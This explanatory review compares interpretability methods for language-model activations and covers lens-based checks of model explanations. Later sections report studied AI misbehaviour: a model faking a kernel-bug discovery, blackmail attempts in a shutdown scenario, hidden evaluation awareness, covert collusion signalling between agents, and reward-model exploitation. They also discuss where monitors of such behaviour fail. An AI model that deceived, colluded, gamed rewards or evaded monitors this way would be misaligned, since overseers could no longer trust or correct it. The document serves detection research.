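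The J-space component also selects its directions separately for each activation, so 25 token directions could explain more variance than 25 principal components do. But PCA uses the directions with the most variance, whatever they represent. If a model's activations have a few dominant directions, PCA would explain a high share of their variance at k = 25, even if those directions reflected only position in the text or other bookkeeping.

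### Independent components

In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) argue that variance is the wrong criterion for finding interpretable directions. They revive independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions along which activations are far from normally distributed. Most random mixtures of features are close to normally distributed, but a meaningful feature should be selective, active at only a few tokens. Suppose the activation along some direction is 0 at 99 out of 100 tokens and 10 at the remaining one. Its standard deviation is about 1, and a normally distributed quantity with that spread would practically never reach 10.

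The method scales every activation to length 1, subtracts the mean and whitens the result, so that every direction has the same variance. It then rotates the axes to make the distributions along them as non-Gaussian as possible. Each axis is one component, and an activation can have a positive or negative amount of it.

Scaling each activation to length 1 reduces the influence of a few very large ones, which had made earlier attempts unstable. Liu and Han also accept a fit if 95% of the components have settled, and otherwise try again with half as many components. With a million activations from GPT-2 Small, these changes increased the number of usable layers from 2 to 10 out of 12.

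Standard ICA whitens the activations, keeping the m leading principal components, and then rotates these into m new axes within the same subspace. All m independent components together therefore explain exactly the same share of variance as the m leading principal components of the same scaled activations. We can't use that share to tell which method has found more meaningful directions.

ICA consistently outperformed PCA across three models in sparse probing, where a simple classifier has to detect a property of the text, such as its language or an author's profession, from a few components. It was competitive with public SAEs on the same test. Liu and Han also found that many independent components match SAE features, while others don't closely match any single feature. ICA takes much less compute than training SAEs for every layer, but it has at most as many components as the activation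 has dimensions, so it cannot have separate directions for all the features that superposition allows.

### Partition into subspaces

Some information may need more than one direction. A model that tracks the previous token, for example, must be able to represent any of thousands of tokens, but only one at a time. Huang and Hahn (2025) propose in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* that such groups of mutually exclusive features share a subspace, with the subspaces of different groups at right angles to each other.

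To find these subspaces, the procedure rotates the activation space and cuts the rotated coordinates into blocks. It adjusts the rotation to reduce the distance between each activation and its nearest neighbour within each block. Neighbours are close when a block contains one group, because the points lie along a few lines, one per feature, but they are farther apart when a block mixes parts of two groups, because the points spread out over all their combinations. The procedure merges two blocks when one still carries a lot of information about the other.

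Together, the blocks explain 100% of the variance by construction, because rotating the activations and splitting them into blocks loses nothing. A single block's share measures only how much activations vary within it. Huang and Hahn therefore tested the partition by its causal effects in GPT-2 Small. They replaced one block's contents with its contents from another text, such as one with a different previous token, and measured how much the model's behaviour changed. If one block holds the information that differs between the texts, nearly all of the effect should come from replacing that block.

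They scored this concentration from 0 (every block has the same effect) towards 1 (a single block has all of it). They also computed it after dividing each effect by the block's variance, so that a block would not score well just for containing more of the activation. Averaged over five tests and the different scalings, their method scored 0.71, compared with 0.38 and 0.32 for two ways of dividing the principal components into blocks and 0.21 for random rotations. In one test, however, after the correction for variance, one arrangement of the principal components scored 0.51 and their method scored 0.38.

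### Natural-language autoencoders

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), reports the highest published share of activation variance explained by a description in words. The method trains two language models instead of adding up directions. Both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer writes a description of an activation, and the reconstructor has to reproduce the activation from that description alone.

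Training begins with summaries of texts, written by Claude Opus 4.5 to emphasise what a model would need to predict the next words. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that give a small reconstruction error, while the reconstructor learns to recover activations from those descriptions. The share of variance explained is typically 30–40% after training on the summaries and 60–80% after reinforcement learning. On the open model Gemma-3-27B, it rose from 38% to 71%. An independent run on a Qwen model, described in the Alignment Forum post *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, reached 70%.

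A description in words can explain 70% of an activation, while token directions explain at most 10% in the J-space result. These figures may seem contradictory because the two methods place different limits on what a description can do.

One difference is length. Choosing 25 tokens from 100,000 takes about 330 bits, not counting the weights, while a description of up to 500 tokens could hold as many as 8,300 bits, though readable prose holds far fewer. The reconstructor matters more. A sum of token directions contains only what is in those directions, but the reconstructor is a language model that has learned which activations go with which texts, so it can add information that usually accompanies a description. Given a description that mentions a formal history of a Korean dynasty, it can add the grammar, register and likely next words of such a history, although the description never states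 them. The 60–80% therefore measures how much of the activation can be predicted from a description, including information the description doesn't express.

The starting share of 30–40% came from summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from the text alone. A good part of the variance can therefore be predicted from a summary of what the model has read, even if the summary contains nothing about the model's own computation. A useful control would give the reconstructor the description of a different passage on the same topic and measure how much of the share remains. The published share uses the mean as its baseline and does not subtract the result of such a control.

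Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also scale activations to length 1, so differences in length don't count towards the variance. This matters for Gemma-3-27B, which has rare activations much longer than the rest.

Explaining more variance does not guarantee a better description. In early runs without the summaries, the text sometimes degenerated into nonsense while the share of variance explained kept rising, because the two models had learned a private code. The released versions show little sign of this, since paraphrasing a description, shuffling its points or translating it into French lowered the share only slightly. The version for Claude Opus 4.6 explained less variance than those for two smaller Claude models, yet it did best on four of five tests of whether the descriptions contain known information. This is only a loose comparison because the target models differ.

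### Comparing the shares

| Method | What names a component | Number active | Share of variance | Chance subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token directions (J-lens) | The token | About 25 | At most 10% | Yes |
| SAEs (Gemma Scope 2) | A label based on texts where the feature is active | 10 to 150 | Rises with dictionary size and number active | No |
| Principal components | Nothing | All k | The maximum for a fixed k-dimensional subspace | No |
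| Independent components | A label based on the strongest examples | All m | The same as m principal components | No |
| Subspace partition | A label based on inputs with similar contents | All subspaces | 100% together | Not applicable |
| Natural-language autoencoders | A written description | Up to about 500 tokens of text | 60–80% | No |

The first and last rows are the least comparable because they differ in the model, the scaling, the baseline and the capacity of the decoder. Principal and independent components are directly comparable on the same scaled activations, and SAEs are comparable with one another at the same layer and L0.

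Public lenses and public SAEs both exist for Llama-3.1-8B, so researchers could compare token directions fairly with learned ones. They could subtract the same mean from the same activations and run gradient pursuit with k = 25 twice, once with the token directions and once with the SAE's decoder directions. Each set would need its own random control of the same size. The SAE would almost certainly explain more, since its directions were learned for this purpose. The gap would show how much of the variance that token directions miss can be captured by a short list of learned features.

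### Labels that can be wrong

Learned directions explain more variance, but they need labels, and a high explained share does not guarantee that they are meaningful. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) shows this using artificial data with known true features. SAEs that choose features by matching pursuit explained the most variance but matched the true features poorly. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries so that the first few features must also work without the rest, matched the true features best but explained a poor share of the variance. *SAEBench* had found the same pattern for Matryoshka SAEs on real language models.

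A label for an SAE feature is a hypothesis about which texts activate it. McDougall and colleagues test these labels automatically. A model is given texts where the feature is active and texts where it isn't, and writes an explanation. In a second round, a model uses the explanation to try to pick out the active texts from a mixed list. Labels for features that are active less often tend to pass this test more easily. But a label can pass and still be too broad, or describe a property that tends to occur alongside the one the model under study uses.

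Natural-language autoencoders skip the labelling step, but their descriptions include false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme are more reliable than claims about details, and that claims repeated at several neighbouring tokens are more often true. Deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking whether an individual claim was true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, while the share of variance explained about doubled.

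The methods also differ in what their labels can describe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave automated auditors a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in a reward model, the system that grades a model's answers during training. One flaw was that the reward model gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for exploiting a reward model, and access to the SAE did not reliably help the auditors. The natural-language autoencoder sometimes described the behaviour as a known reward-model bias, and auditors with access to it identified the underlying cause more often, even without the training data.

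## What the remaining variance carries

In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, about nine tenths of the activation variance lies outside the J-space component. Part of this remainder is information the model uses without putting it into word form. Another part is content the Jacobian lens can't name, such as a long word or a relation between two concepts. Some variance remains uninterpreted, including nearly all the variance in the early layers. Experiments show that the first two parts exist, but none measures how much of the variance each accounts for.

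### Features without a word

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses a sparse autoencoder with 1 million features to look at what lies outside the J-space. For each feature, Gurnee and colleagues passed its direction through the J-lens, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score s. They then measured how sharply the scores peak on a few tokens:

κ = average of ((s − mean) / standard deviation)⁴ − 3

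This quantity, the excess kurtosis, is 0 for normally distributed scores. If ten tokens out of 100,000 score 20 standard deviations above the others, it is about 15, because raising deviations to the fourth power gives outliers much more weight.

A feature for numeric constraints and ranges has a κ of 20.9, higher than about 99.9% of features. Its top tokens are forms of the word "limit" in several languages. It is active on phrases such as "strictly positive" and "restricted by a half-plane", where the model is not about to write "limit". Two features with low κ have top tokens unrelated to what they respond to. One responds to the loop variable in a countdown loop and has a κ of 0.3, and the other responds to the first digit of a page range in a citation and has a κ of 0.5.

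A high κ alone does not show that a feature represents an abstract concept, because a feature that just triggers the next word also has peaked scores. The researchers therefore excluded features whose top ten tokens included the actual next token more than 10% of the time. The remaining features with κ above a baseline made up at most about 15% of the whole dictionary. Features with low κ mostly tracked syntax and surface details of the text.

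The 15% is a share of features and can't be converted into a share of variance. Features aligned with the J-space activate more strongly than average but, in the later workspace layers, less often. The count also depends on how finely the autoencoder splits its features. The fourth power in κ also removes the sign, so a feature that strongly suppresses a few words gets a high κ even though a sum of token directions with nonnegative weights can't reconstruct it.

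Still, the low-κ features show that variance outside the J-space can be interpretable. One such feature has the clear description "first digit of a page range in a citation", but the vocabulary has no token for this concept, and the model's output rarely has to refer to it.

### Using information without its word

The model may or may not use a feature that lies outside the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with tasks that need the same information for different purposes. In the first experiment, the model reads a Spanish passage that never names the language. The researchers then swap the activation's components along the "Spanish" and "French" directions at the question's tokens.

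| Task | Normal response | Response after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language (it includes a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

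Across eight passages, the answers to the first four kinds of question followed the swap on essentially every trial, but the swap had little effect on the last two tasks. The name of the language appeared in the J-lens readout at similar rates in all six tasks, so a word in the readout need not contribute to the task.

However, the swap left the tokens of the passage unchanged, so the model could have continued the text by using attention to retrieve "Spanish" from them. The experiment shows that fluent continuation does not depend on the word at the question tokens, but it doesn't rule out a role for the J-space elsewhere.

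The second experiment avoids this problem by making the swap at every position. The model sees a passage with lines of similar length and has to continue it with line breaks in the right place, state the length of a line in characters, or give the first letter of that number. For one passage, the model gave the length as "46" and the first letter as "F". When the researchers swapped every count in the forties for the corresponding count in the sixties, the answers became "65" and "S", but the line breaks stayed where they were.

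When the model was only continuing the text, no number appeared among the top three tokens of the J-lens readout at any position in the prompt. Numbers appeared at twenty positions when the question asked for the count, and at more when it asked for the first letter, although that answer didn't require writing a number. The pattern held across eleven passages, and the model did all three tasks correctly on nearly every trial.

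This makes sense because the J-lens labels a direction by what it makes the model likely to say. A representation of line length that is used only to place line breaks makes a line break more likely, so there is no reason to expect it to lie along a number's direction, even if it tracks the length accurately.

The J-lens directions for numbers may be poor. In a separate test of simple questions about number words, Gurnee and colleagues swapped one number for another in 48 trials and never got the new answer at normal strength. They could not tell whether the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or represents them along directions that the lens misses. This is less of a concern in the line-length experiment, where swaps along number directions did change the answers when the model had to report or reason about the count.

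Another experiment directly measured information outside the J-space. It used a linear probe for each of four properties: programming language, verb tense, part of speech and capitalisation. Each probe is a direction that separates two kinds of text. The researchers removed the J-space component from each probe, then showed the model JavaScript and told it to imagine the code was Python.

The instruction raised "python" in the J-lens readout but hardly changed the probe's output. Across all four properties, such instructions raised the property's name in the readout by several standard deviations and shifted the probe's output by about one at most, while text that actually had the property shifted it by three to six. A real past-tense sentence shifted the tense probe's output by six standard deviations, but "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking.

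A probe can detect information the model never uses, but the model's behaviour suggests that it uses these kinds of properties. When given a passage with British spelling and asked for the next word, the model wrote "colour", although the dialect's name appeared at few or no positions in the readout.

### Content the lens cannot name

The clearest gap in the J-lens's vocabulary is multi-token words. Swapping directions for the full names "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven" changed the model's answer about the composer of *Swan Lake*, but swapping the J-lens directions for the fragments "tch" and "beeth" did not work. The fragments evidently don't capture the direction the model uses for the person, so much of that direction must end up in the remainder.

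Relations between concepts are harder to recover, because even a complete vocabulary would not include them. A readout with "model", "user" and "deceive" doesn't show whether the model is deceiving the user or the user is deceiving the model. If an activation is a plain sum of token directions, the sum is the same in both cases.

The weights could in principle encode who acts on whom. A model could give the person acting a weight of 2 and the other person a weight of 1, so that 2 × doctor + nurse and doctor + 2 × nurse describe opposite situations. Dawlah and colleagues tested whether the J-space component contains any such information. They wrote 2,400 sentences about three pairs of people, such as a doctor and a nurse, and varied who acts on whom, who comes first, and the grammatical construction. They then used a linear classifier to identify a person's role from the vector at the end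 of the sentence, a task where guessing would be 50% accurate.

| Vector given to the classifier | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Remainder | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| Projection onto 16 random directions | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| J-space component, 16 tokens | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

The remainder contains almost all the information about roles that the classifier could detect. The J-space component scores low partly because it is small, since the random projection scores only slightly higher. As noted earlier, the fixed random projection is also an imperfect control. The safest conclusion is that the J-space component has no special role in recording who does what.

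The classifier also failed to generalize to new pairs of people. When Dawlah and colleagues trained it on two pairs and tested it on the third, its accuracy on the whole activation fell to 28%, below chance. The model may represent roles differently for each pair at the end of a sentence, or the classifier may have learned patterns specific to the training pairs. Either way, the 98% does not mean the researchers have found a direction for "the one who acts".

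Removing the ten most active token directions from the activation at the person's own word reduced Gemma-3-27B-IT's accuracy on questions about roles from 99% to 74%. The model could still match people to professional cues 92% of the time, and removing random directions caused almost no damage specific to roles. The other two models showed no clear damage of this kind. So in at least one model, working out roles depends partly on the J-space, even though the classifier can't recover the result from the J-space component.

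Dawlah and colleagues also tried steering activations along role directions and found that this affected roles no more than the controls did. The result is weak evidence because a check of their editing method failed in all three models.

A model may represent some abstractions as single directions that correspond only loosely to any token. Suppose such a direction were an equal mixture of 400 token directions at right angles to one another. Any 25 of them would explain 25/400, or about 6%, of its squared length, and no token would stand out.

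*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which replicates the core claims on Qwen3.6-27B, gives a possible example of an abstraction with an odd label. On ambiguous sentences, the readout includes Chinese characters for "what does this mean", and preliminary evidence suggests that they causally affect how the model interprets the sentence. A concept like "this needs interpreting" has no obvious one-word name in English, and a reader could easily dismiss the characters as noise.

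Gurnee and colleagues also report middle-layer readouts they can't interpret. They don't know whether these come from noise in the averaging, concepts without a one-token name, or real content they fail to recognise.

### Most of a concept's own vector

The direction for a concept also lies mostly outside the J-space, even when the concept has a one-word name. When Gurnee and colleagues split concept vectors into a token part and a remainder, the remainder had about 93% of the variance. A concept vector contains everything that distinguishes the activation for one concept from the average activation for others. Besides the word itself, the vector for "France" could include information that it is a proper noun and a place, how it is spelled, and what kind of text usually follows.

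Suppose a concept's vector is the sum of fifteen parts of equal length at right angles to one another, and one of them represents the concept's name. The name then accounts for only 1/15, or 6.7%, of the squared length, even though no other part is larger. A low share may therefore simply mean that the concept has many other properties, each represented about as strongly as the name.

Errors in the token directions would lower the share further. If the best combination of J-lens vectors has a cosine of 0.5 with the direction the model uses for the name, it explains 0.5², or 25%, of that direction and leaves 75% in the remainder. There is some evidence of such errors. In the early workspace layers, the next layer amplifies the SAE features with the highest κ even more strongly than it amplifies the J-lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues suggest these features may be closer to the directions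 the model uses.

The remainder also contains enough information to identify the concept. In questions with an unspoken intermediate step, swapping only the remainder of the probe for that step changed the answer to match the new concept in 28% of trials. Swapping only the J-space component did so in 61%. When the researchers held the concept's token directions at their original values while swapping the remainder, the 28% fell to 6%. So later layers can apparently recover a concept from the remainder and convert it into word form, and most of the remainder's effect on the answer depends on that conversion.

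### The early layers

In the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the J-lens readout is mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations. The early layers may be doing low-level processing and not yet contain anything the model could put into words. Or they may contain such content in a form the lens can't recover, because the lens uses an average linear map from each layer to the end of the model, and the early layers are far from the end. J-lens vectors also have a different geometry in these layers than in the middle layers, but both explanations predict that.

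To find out whether anything changes in the model itself where readable content begins, the researchers gave it ambiguous inputs. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the blank with a mixture of the input vectors for two countries:

(1 − α) × country B + α × country A

They increased α from 0 to 1 and measured where the resulting activation h lay between the activations for the pure inputs, h_A and h_B:

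position = (h − h_B) · (h_A − h_B) / ‖h_A − h_B‖²

The position is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A. For example, if h_B is (0, 0), h_A is (10, 0) and h is (3, 5), the position is 30/100, or 0.3. The measurement doesn't use the J-lens, so flaws in the lens can't affect it.

Across sixteen pairs of countries and forty sentences, the position in the early layers rose roughly in proportion to α. From about layer 38, it stayed near 0 or 1 and switched abruptly between them. The researchers also measured the increase in α needed to move the position from 0.1 to 0.9, which would be 0.8 if the response were exactly proportional. The required increase fell steeply between about layers 21 and 42, so the change begins well before layer 38.

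They made this second measurement separately for the part of the activation along the two countries' J-lens directions and for the remainder after removing the top sixteen J-lens vectors. Both parts switched between countries more abruptly in deeper layers, but the J-lens part did so earlier. About halfway through the model, the J-lens part had usually settled on one country even for the most ambiguous mixtures, while many activations in the remainder still lay near the midpoint. Both had settled by the middle of the workspace layers. The part outside the J-space therefore also distinguishes one country from another.

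These results support the view that the workspace layers differ functionally from the early ones, but they do not show that the early layers lack content the model could express. The model might still be able to describe an activation halfway between France and China. For unmixed inputs, the country's name began to appear in the J-lens readout after only a few layers, so the lens can recover some content there, although in that case it only has to recover the word at the current position.

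The R-lens, which changes the backward pass to limit the build-up of errors, provides evidence for the other explanation. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* describes a prompt with the misspelling "aganst". The R-lens ranks "against" first at layer 4, while the J-lens never finds it at that position. The post also reports the earliest layer at which classifiers trained to tell ten related concepts apart are almost perfectly accurate. The R-lens finds the relevant concept closer to that layer than the J-lens does, and for landmarks it finds the concept even before that layer.

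The removal experiment in the same post is not conclusive about the early layers, because it removed directions either from all layers or from the first half of the model. If the workspace begins at about 38% of the depth, as in Sonnet 4.5, the first half includes some workspace layers, and the loss of accuracy could come from removing directions there.

Noise in the fit may also exaggerate the J-lens's failures. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a public release of matched lenses, fits each one on 25 prompts, compared with 1,000 for Sonnet 4.5. If the modified backward pass reduces noise, it would give the R-lens an advantage at 25 prompts that might shrink with more data. Gurnee and colleagues found only modest gains from more data, but their tests counted a concept as found if it appeared at any layer, so they could have missed an improvement confined to early layers.

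A more direct test could use the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is". Researchers could replace "Japan" with "China" along R-lens directions, only in the first third of the layers, and see whether the answer changes from Tokyo to Beijing. They could then repeat the swap with ordinary probe directions, built from other prompts that imply each country without naming it. If the R-lens swap worked, the early layers would contain a usable, word-linked representation that the J-lens misses. If only the probe swap worked, the country would be present but not yet in word form. If both failed, even with strong swaps, the model probably would not have computed the country by that depth.

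## Checking a model's explanation of its answer

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of features computed the rough size of the sum, and another computed its last digit from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how the model got the answer, its reply described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

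The model learned to explain addition from texts that people wrote. Its explanation doesn't have to match how it adds, because it learned to add by whatever method predicted the right digits.

Reasoning that a model writes before it answers can also leave out what influenced the answer, though it could be more faithful than an explanation written afterward because the answer can depend on it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues added hints to questions and examined the cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet left the hint out of its reasoning in 75% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 61%.

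*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites a 2026 comparison by the UK AI Security Institute of whether models notice they are being tested. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but it mentioned being evaluated without being asked only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%. Counting only unprompted mentions would therefore suggest that the newer model notices tests less often. Because the question itself may prompt the model to recognise the test, the difference between 45.5% and 2.3% doesn't measure how often the model noticed a test without mentioning it.

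### The procedure, worked on one sum

Suppose a model answers "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7" with 49 and explains that it added 4 and 17, doubled the result and added 7. We can check this explanation with the Jacobian lens as follows:

1. **List the intermediate concepts that the explanation implies.** Here they are 21 and then 42. It also helps to list what another method would produce. Multiplying out the bracket gives 8 and 34, which also add up to 42, so only 21 distinguishes the two methods. Make the list before looking at any readout.
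2. **Choose positions and layers.** The last token of the prompt is a natural position, because the model has to produce the answer from there. The workspace layers are the best range.
3. **Read the lens.** Track the rank of each listed number from layer to layer, instead of searching the top tokens for something that looks relevant.
4. **Compare with control prompts.** "(4 + 18) * 2 + 5" also equals 49, but its intermediates are 22 and 44. If 21 ranks equally high on this prompt, its presence has little to do with the calculation.
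5. **Intervene.** Swap 21 for 30 in the layers before 42 appears. If the model follows the explained route, it should answer 67.
6. **Decide what any missing concept means.** The lens may have missed it, or the model may have used another method.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports readings for this sum in Claude Opus 4.5. The numbers 21, 42 and 49 are all absent through roughly the first third of the layers, then rise together through the early workspace layers. They separate around layer 71, where 21 ranks first. About eight layers later 42 ranks first, and 49 does so only in the final layers.

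The joint climb is weak evidence for any particular method, because a general representation of "some number" could raise all three. The order in which they reach the top is more informative. Gurnee and colleagues confirmed this order with activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another to find where they matter. The layers that mattered for each step matched those where the numbers appeared in the lens output.

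These findings support the order of steps in the explanation, but they don't show how the model got from 4 and 17 to 21. It could have combined a rough estimate of the sum with its last digit, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did. The lens can test the results that an explanation names, but not the method within a step. It probably wouldn't have revealed Haiku's method either, because no single token represents a feature like "the sum is somewhere near 92".

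Swaps need their own check because the direction for an intermediate might already contain part of the answer. If the "spider" direction included some "8", swapping it for "ant" could change the answer without the model reasoning about an animal. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers themselves. Swaps of the intermediates took effect about 17 percent earlier in the model than swaps of the answers, so they did not work just by changing the answer directly.

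A single failed swap doesn't refute an explanation. On 50 two-step factual questions with known intermediate steps, swaps produced the expected new answer in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In a larger experiment, 76 of 192 swaps worked at normal strength and 101 at double strength. Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present in the readout. After a failed swap, it is therefore worth trying a stronger one and testing the same pair of words on a question where the model's intermediate step is known.

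### Content that the text leaves out

We can also run the check in reverse, by looking for concepts in the readout that the model's text never mentions.

In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes such as improving animal welfare and keeping food costs low. When it had a clear preference, they wrote the start of its reply so that it chose the other option. In 88% of cases, the model went on to argue for that option as though it had made the choice itself. In 11% it ended its turn, and in the one remaining case it said only that it had no preferences.

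"BUT" in capitals appeared strongly in the J-lens readout right after the words that selected the option. It was much weaker when the researchers selected the option the model preferred. An argument for either option might well include a "but" later on, so that alone would not explain the difference. "BUT" was also much weaker when the researchers made the model state a factual error, after which the model nearly always corrected the error or ended its turn. Other words of conflict, such as "false" and "although", were common after factual errors too, so they don't point specifically to a violated preference. The researchers did not report removing "BUT" to see whether the argument changed, so the readout is evidence of an unspoken objection but doesn't show that the objection affected the argument.

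The readouts can also reveal deception before the text does. In one coding session, Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in an operating system's kernel, so it decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The readout showed "panic" at the comma where the model switched to this plan and "fake" at the verb "add", before any word related to deception appeared in its text.

An experiment with a blackmail scenario tested whether such content affects what the model does. Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learns an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down. "Fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readout early in the prompt. The researchers then removed about 30 directions for words like these from the workspace layers and ran each of six versions of the scenario 30 times. The model wrote that the scenario was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in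 13 of 180 runs, up from 0.

Removing the direction for "fictional" also makes it harder for the model to write that word, so part of the drop from 71% may reflect difficulty saying "fictional" rather than a failure to recognise the test. The blackmail attempts suggest that the model's assessment of the situation also changed. However, the altered runs were compared with unaltered ones, and removing 30 unrelated directions would have been a stricter control. The model still declined to blackmail on ethical grounds in the large majority of altered runs, so recognising the test was only one reason for its good behaviour.

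### Tests where the truth is known

In the cases above, nobody knows independently what the model actually recognised. Donnelly and colleagues addressed this with a model organism, a model that researchers train to have a known property so they can test methods on it.

Researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 synthetic documents about a fictional series of models called X100, which print the sign "§" whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training kept the sign in the model's replies but removed mentions of evaluation from its reasoning. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, the resulting model printed the sign in 99.7% of replies but wrote that it was answering a test question in only 17%.

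The sign depends strongly on whether the model is told that it is being evaluated. On a set of harmful requests, telling the model this in the system prompt raised the rate from 5.0% to 94.3%. Telling it that it was not being evaluated brought the rate below 1% on every dataset tested.

The researchers then tried to predict the sign from earlier activations. For the J-lens, they compared the probabilities of words related to evaluation and words related to ordinary use. The table gives the AUC, the chance that a random run with the sign scores higher than a random run without it. Guessing gives 0.5. All the scores come from the position just before the model starts reasoning.

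| Prompts | J-lens word score | Best linear probe | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (conversations with real users) | 0.821 | 0.794 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning questions) | 0.777 | 0.850 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench (tests of evaluation awareness) | 0.657 | 0.512 | 0.702 |
| Triggers (tests of evaluation awareness) | 0.516 | 0.527 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.717 | 0.661 | 0.632 |

Even these modest figures are probably too high. The J-lens score in the table is the best of 22 that the researchers tried, and the one they label Anthropic's had a median of only 0.531. On BBH, every prompt begins with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.973, so the methods may have detected the prompt's format rather than how the model processed it. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is reliable, even though their model relies on conspicuous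 cues.

The result could also be due to the label. The sign tends to appear on prompts where the original Qwen model wrote that it was answering a test question. It is slightly less common where that model wrote that someone might be testing its intentions, so it captures only one kind of evaluation awareness. Training may also have linked exam-like formats directly to the sign, in which case the model could produce the sign with little or no representation of the word "evaluation".

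Gurnee and colleagues obtained a better figure on Opus 4.6, an AUC of 0.853, using a score that compares the words "fictional" and "simulation" with 100 unrelated words. But the labels came from natural-language autoencoders, which can be wrong. The score changed as expected when they steered the model towards or away from thinking it was in a test, and it fell on all 11 sets of prompts that they rewrote to look more realistic. However, six of 16 evaluations did not score above ordinary conversations with Claude. The score seems better suited to comparing averages before and after a change than to deciding whether the model recognised a particular test.

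Molinari and Bettineschi could also compare their results with a known truth, because the collusion benchmark they used gives some agents secret instructions to work together. Besides comparing pairs of agents, they read individual agents' J-lens readouts just before each reply, using the open model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Words for misrepresentation, concealment or remorse appeared in the readouts for 86 of 100 colluding agents, and for 33 of the same 100 agents when the instructions were honest.

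The researchers' strongest evidence comes from a card game in which one agent uses casual table talk to secretly tell another whether the count of the cards is negative, neutral or hot. The researchers swapped the "HOT" and "Negative" directions in the receiving agent at every position except the last, where it states the count. With the swap at 1.25 times normal strength, the agent read 57% of negative hands as hot, compared with 2% without the swap and at most 2% when the researchers swapped the directions for random pairs of words. At normal strength, it read 30% as hot. The agent therefore decoded the signal at least partly through these two directions.

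### False alarms

A false-alarm rate of 33 in 100 would be a serious problem in practice. If 100 out of 10,000 agents were colluding, the word groups would flag 86 of them along with about 3,270 honest agents, so fewer than 3% of the flags would be correct.

The 86% is probably also too high, because Molinari and Bettineschi built the word groups from words that were unusually common in the colluders' own readouts. A fairer test would choose the words on half of the scenarios and count them on the other half. The two researchers also tested a fixed list of 18 words, such as "secret", "scheme" and "partner". Its average AUC for separating whole runs with and without collusion was 0.745 on the core scenarios, compared with 0.993 for probes trained on labelled examples. On one of the four models, the fixed list did worse than guessing.

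Some of the words may only reflect the instructions. A colluder's prompt, unlike its honest counterpart's, contains private instructions to mislead people, so "mislead" could appear because the model processed its prompt. Gurnee and colleagues found that mentioning a concept put it in the J-space on most trials, and that asking the model to focus on it added only a little. A good control prompt therefore mentions the same concepts but gives the model no reason to use them.

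All four agents had read the same public messages, so Molinari and Bettineschi reduced this problem by looking for concepts that two agents shared and the other two did not. They found such a concept in the colluding pair in 35 of 50 runs, and in any pair in only 4 of 50 honest runs. But the comparison can't remove words that come from the pair's private instructions.

A word can also appear in the readout because it helps the model avoid outputting that word. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 sentences that implied a concept, such as one about a trip with croissants and the Louvre, and asked it to name either the country described or a different one. Removing "France" from the early workspace layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but it made the model wrongly answer "France" about five times as often when asked for a different country. The early representation apparently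 helped the model avoid the word.

Words such as "blackmail" or "fraud" in a readout could be part of a plan or part of a decision against it. The "remorse" group in the colluders' readouts is also ambiguous, because it includes "apologies" and a Chinese word for "sorry", which might be the start of a refusal. Removing a word can help distinguish these interpretations if doing so makes the bad behaviour more or less common.

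### When an expected concept is missing

A concept can be missing from the readout because it has no single-token name or because the task is automatic. Well-practised deception could also be automatic, so the lens could miss it. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring the J-space is enough to detect deception.

Removing the strongest J-lens directions at each position made Sonnet 4.5 much worse at school maths problems that it had to answer directly, but its performance fell much less when it could write out the steps. A model that has written "21" has less need to keep it in the J-space. In that case, the check should cover the positions where the model writes each step, and editing the written number may be a better test than swapping a direction.

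| Result of the check | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|
| The concept appears, and swapping it changes the answer as predicted | The model used the concept in this case. |
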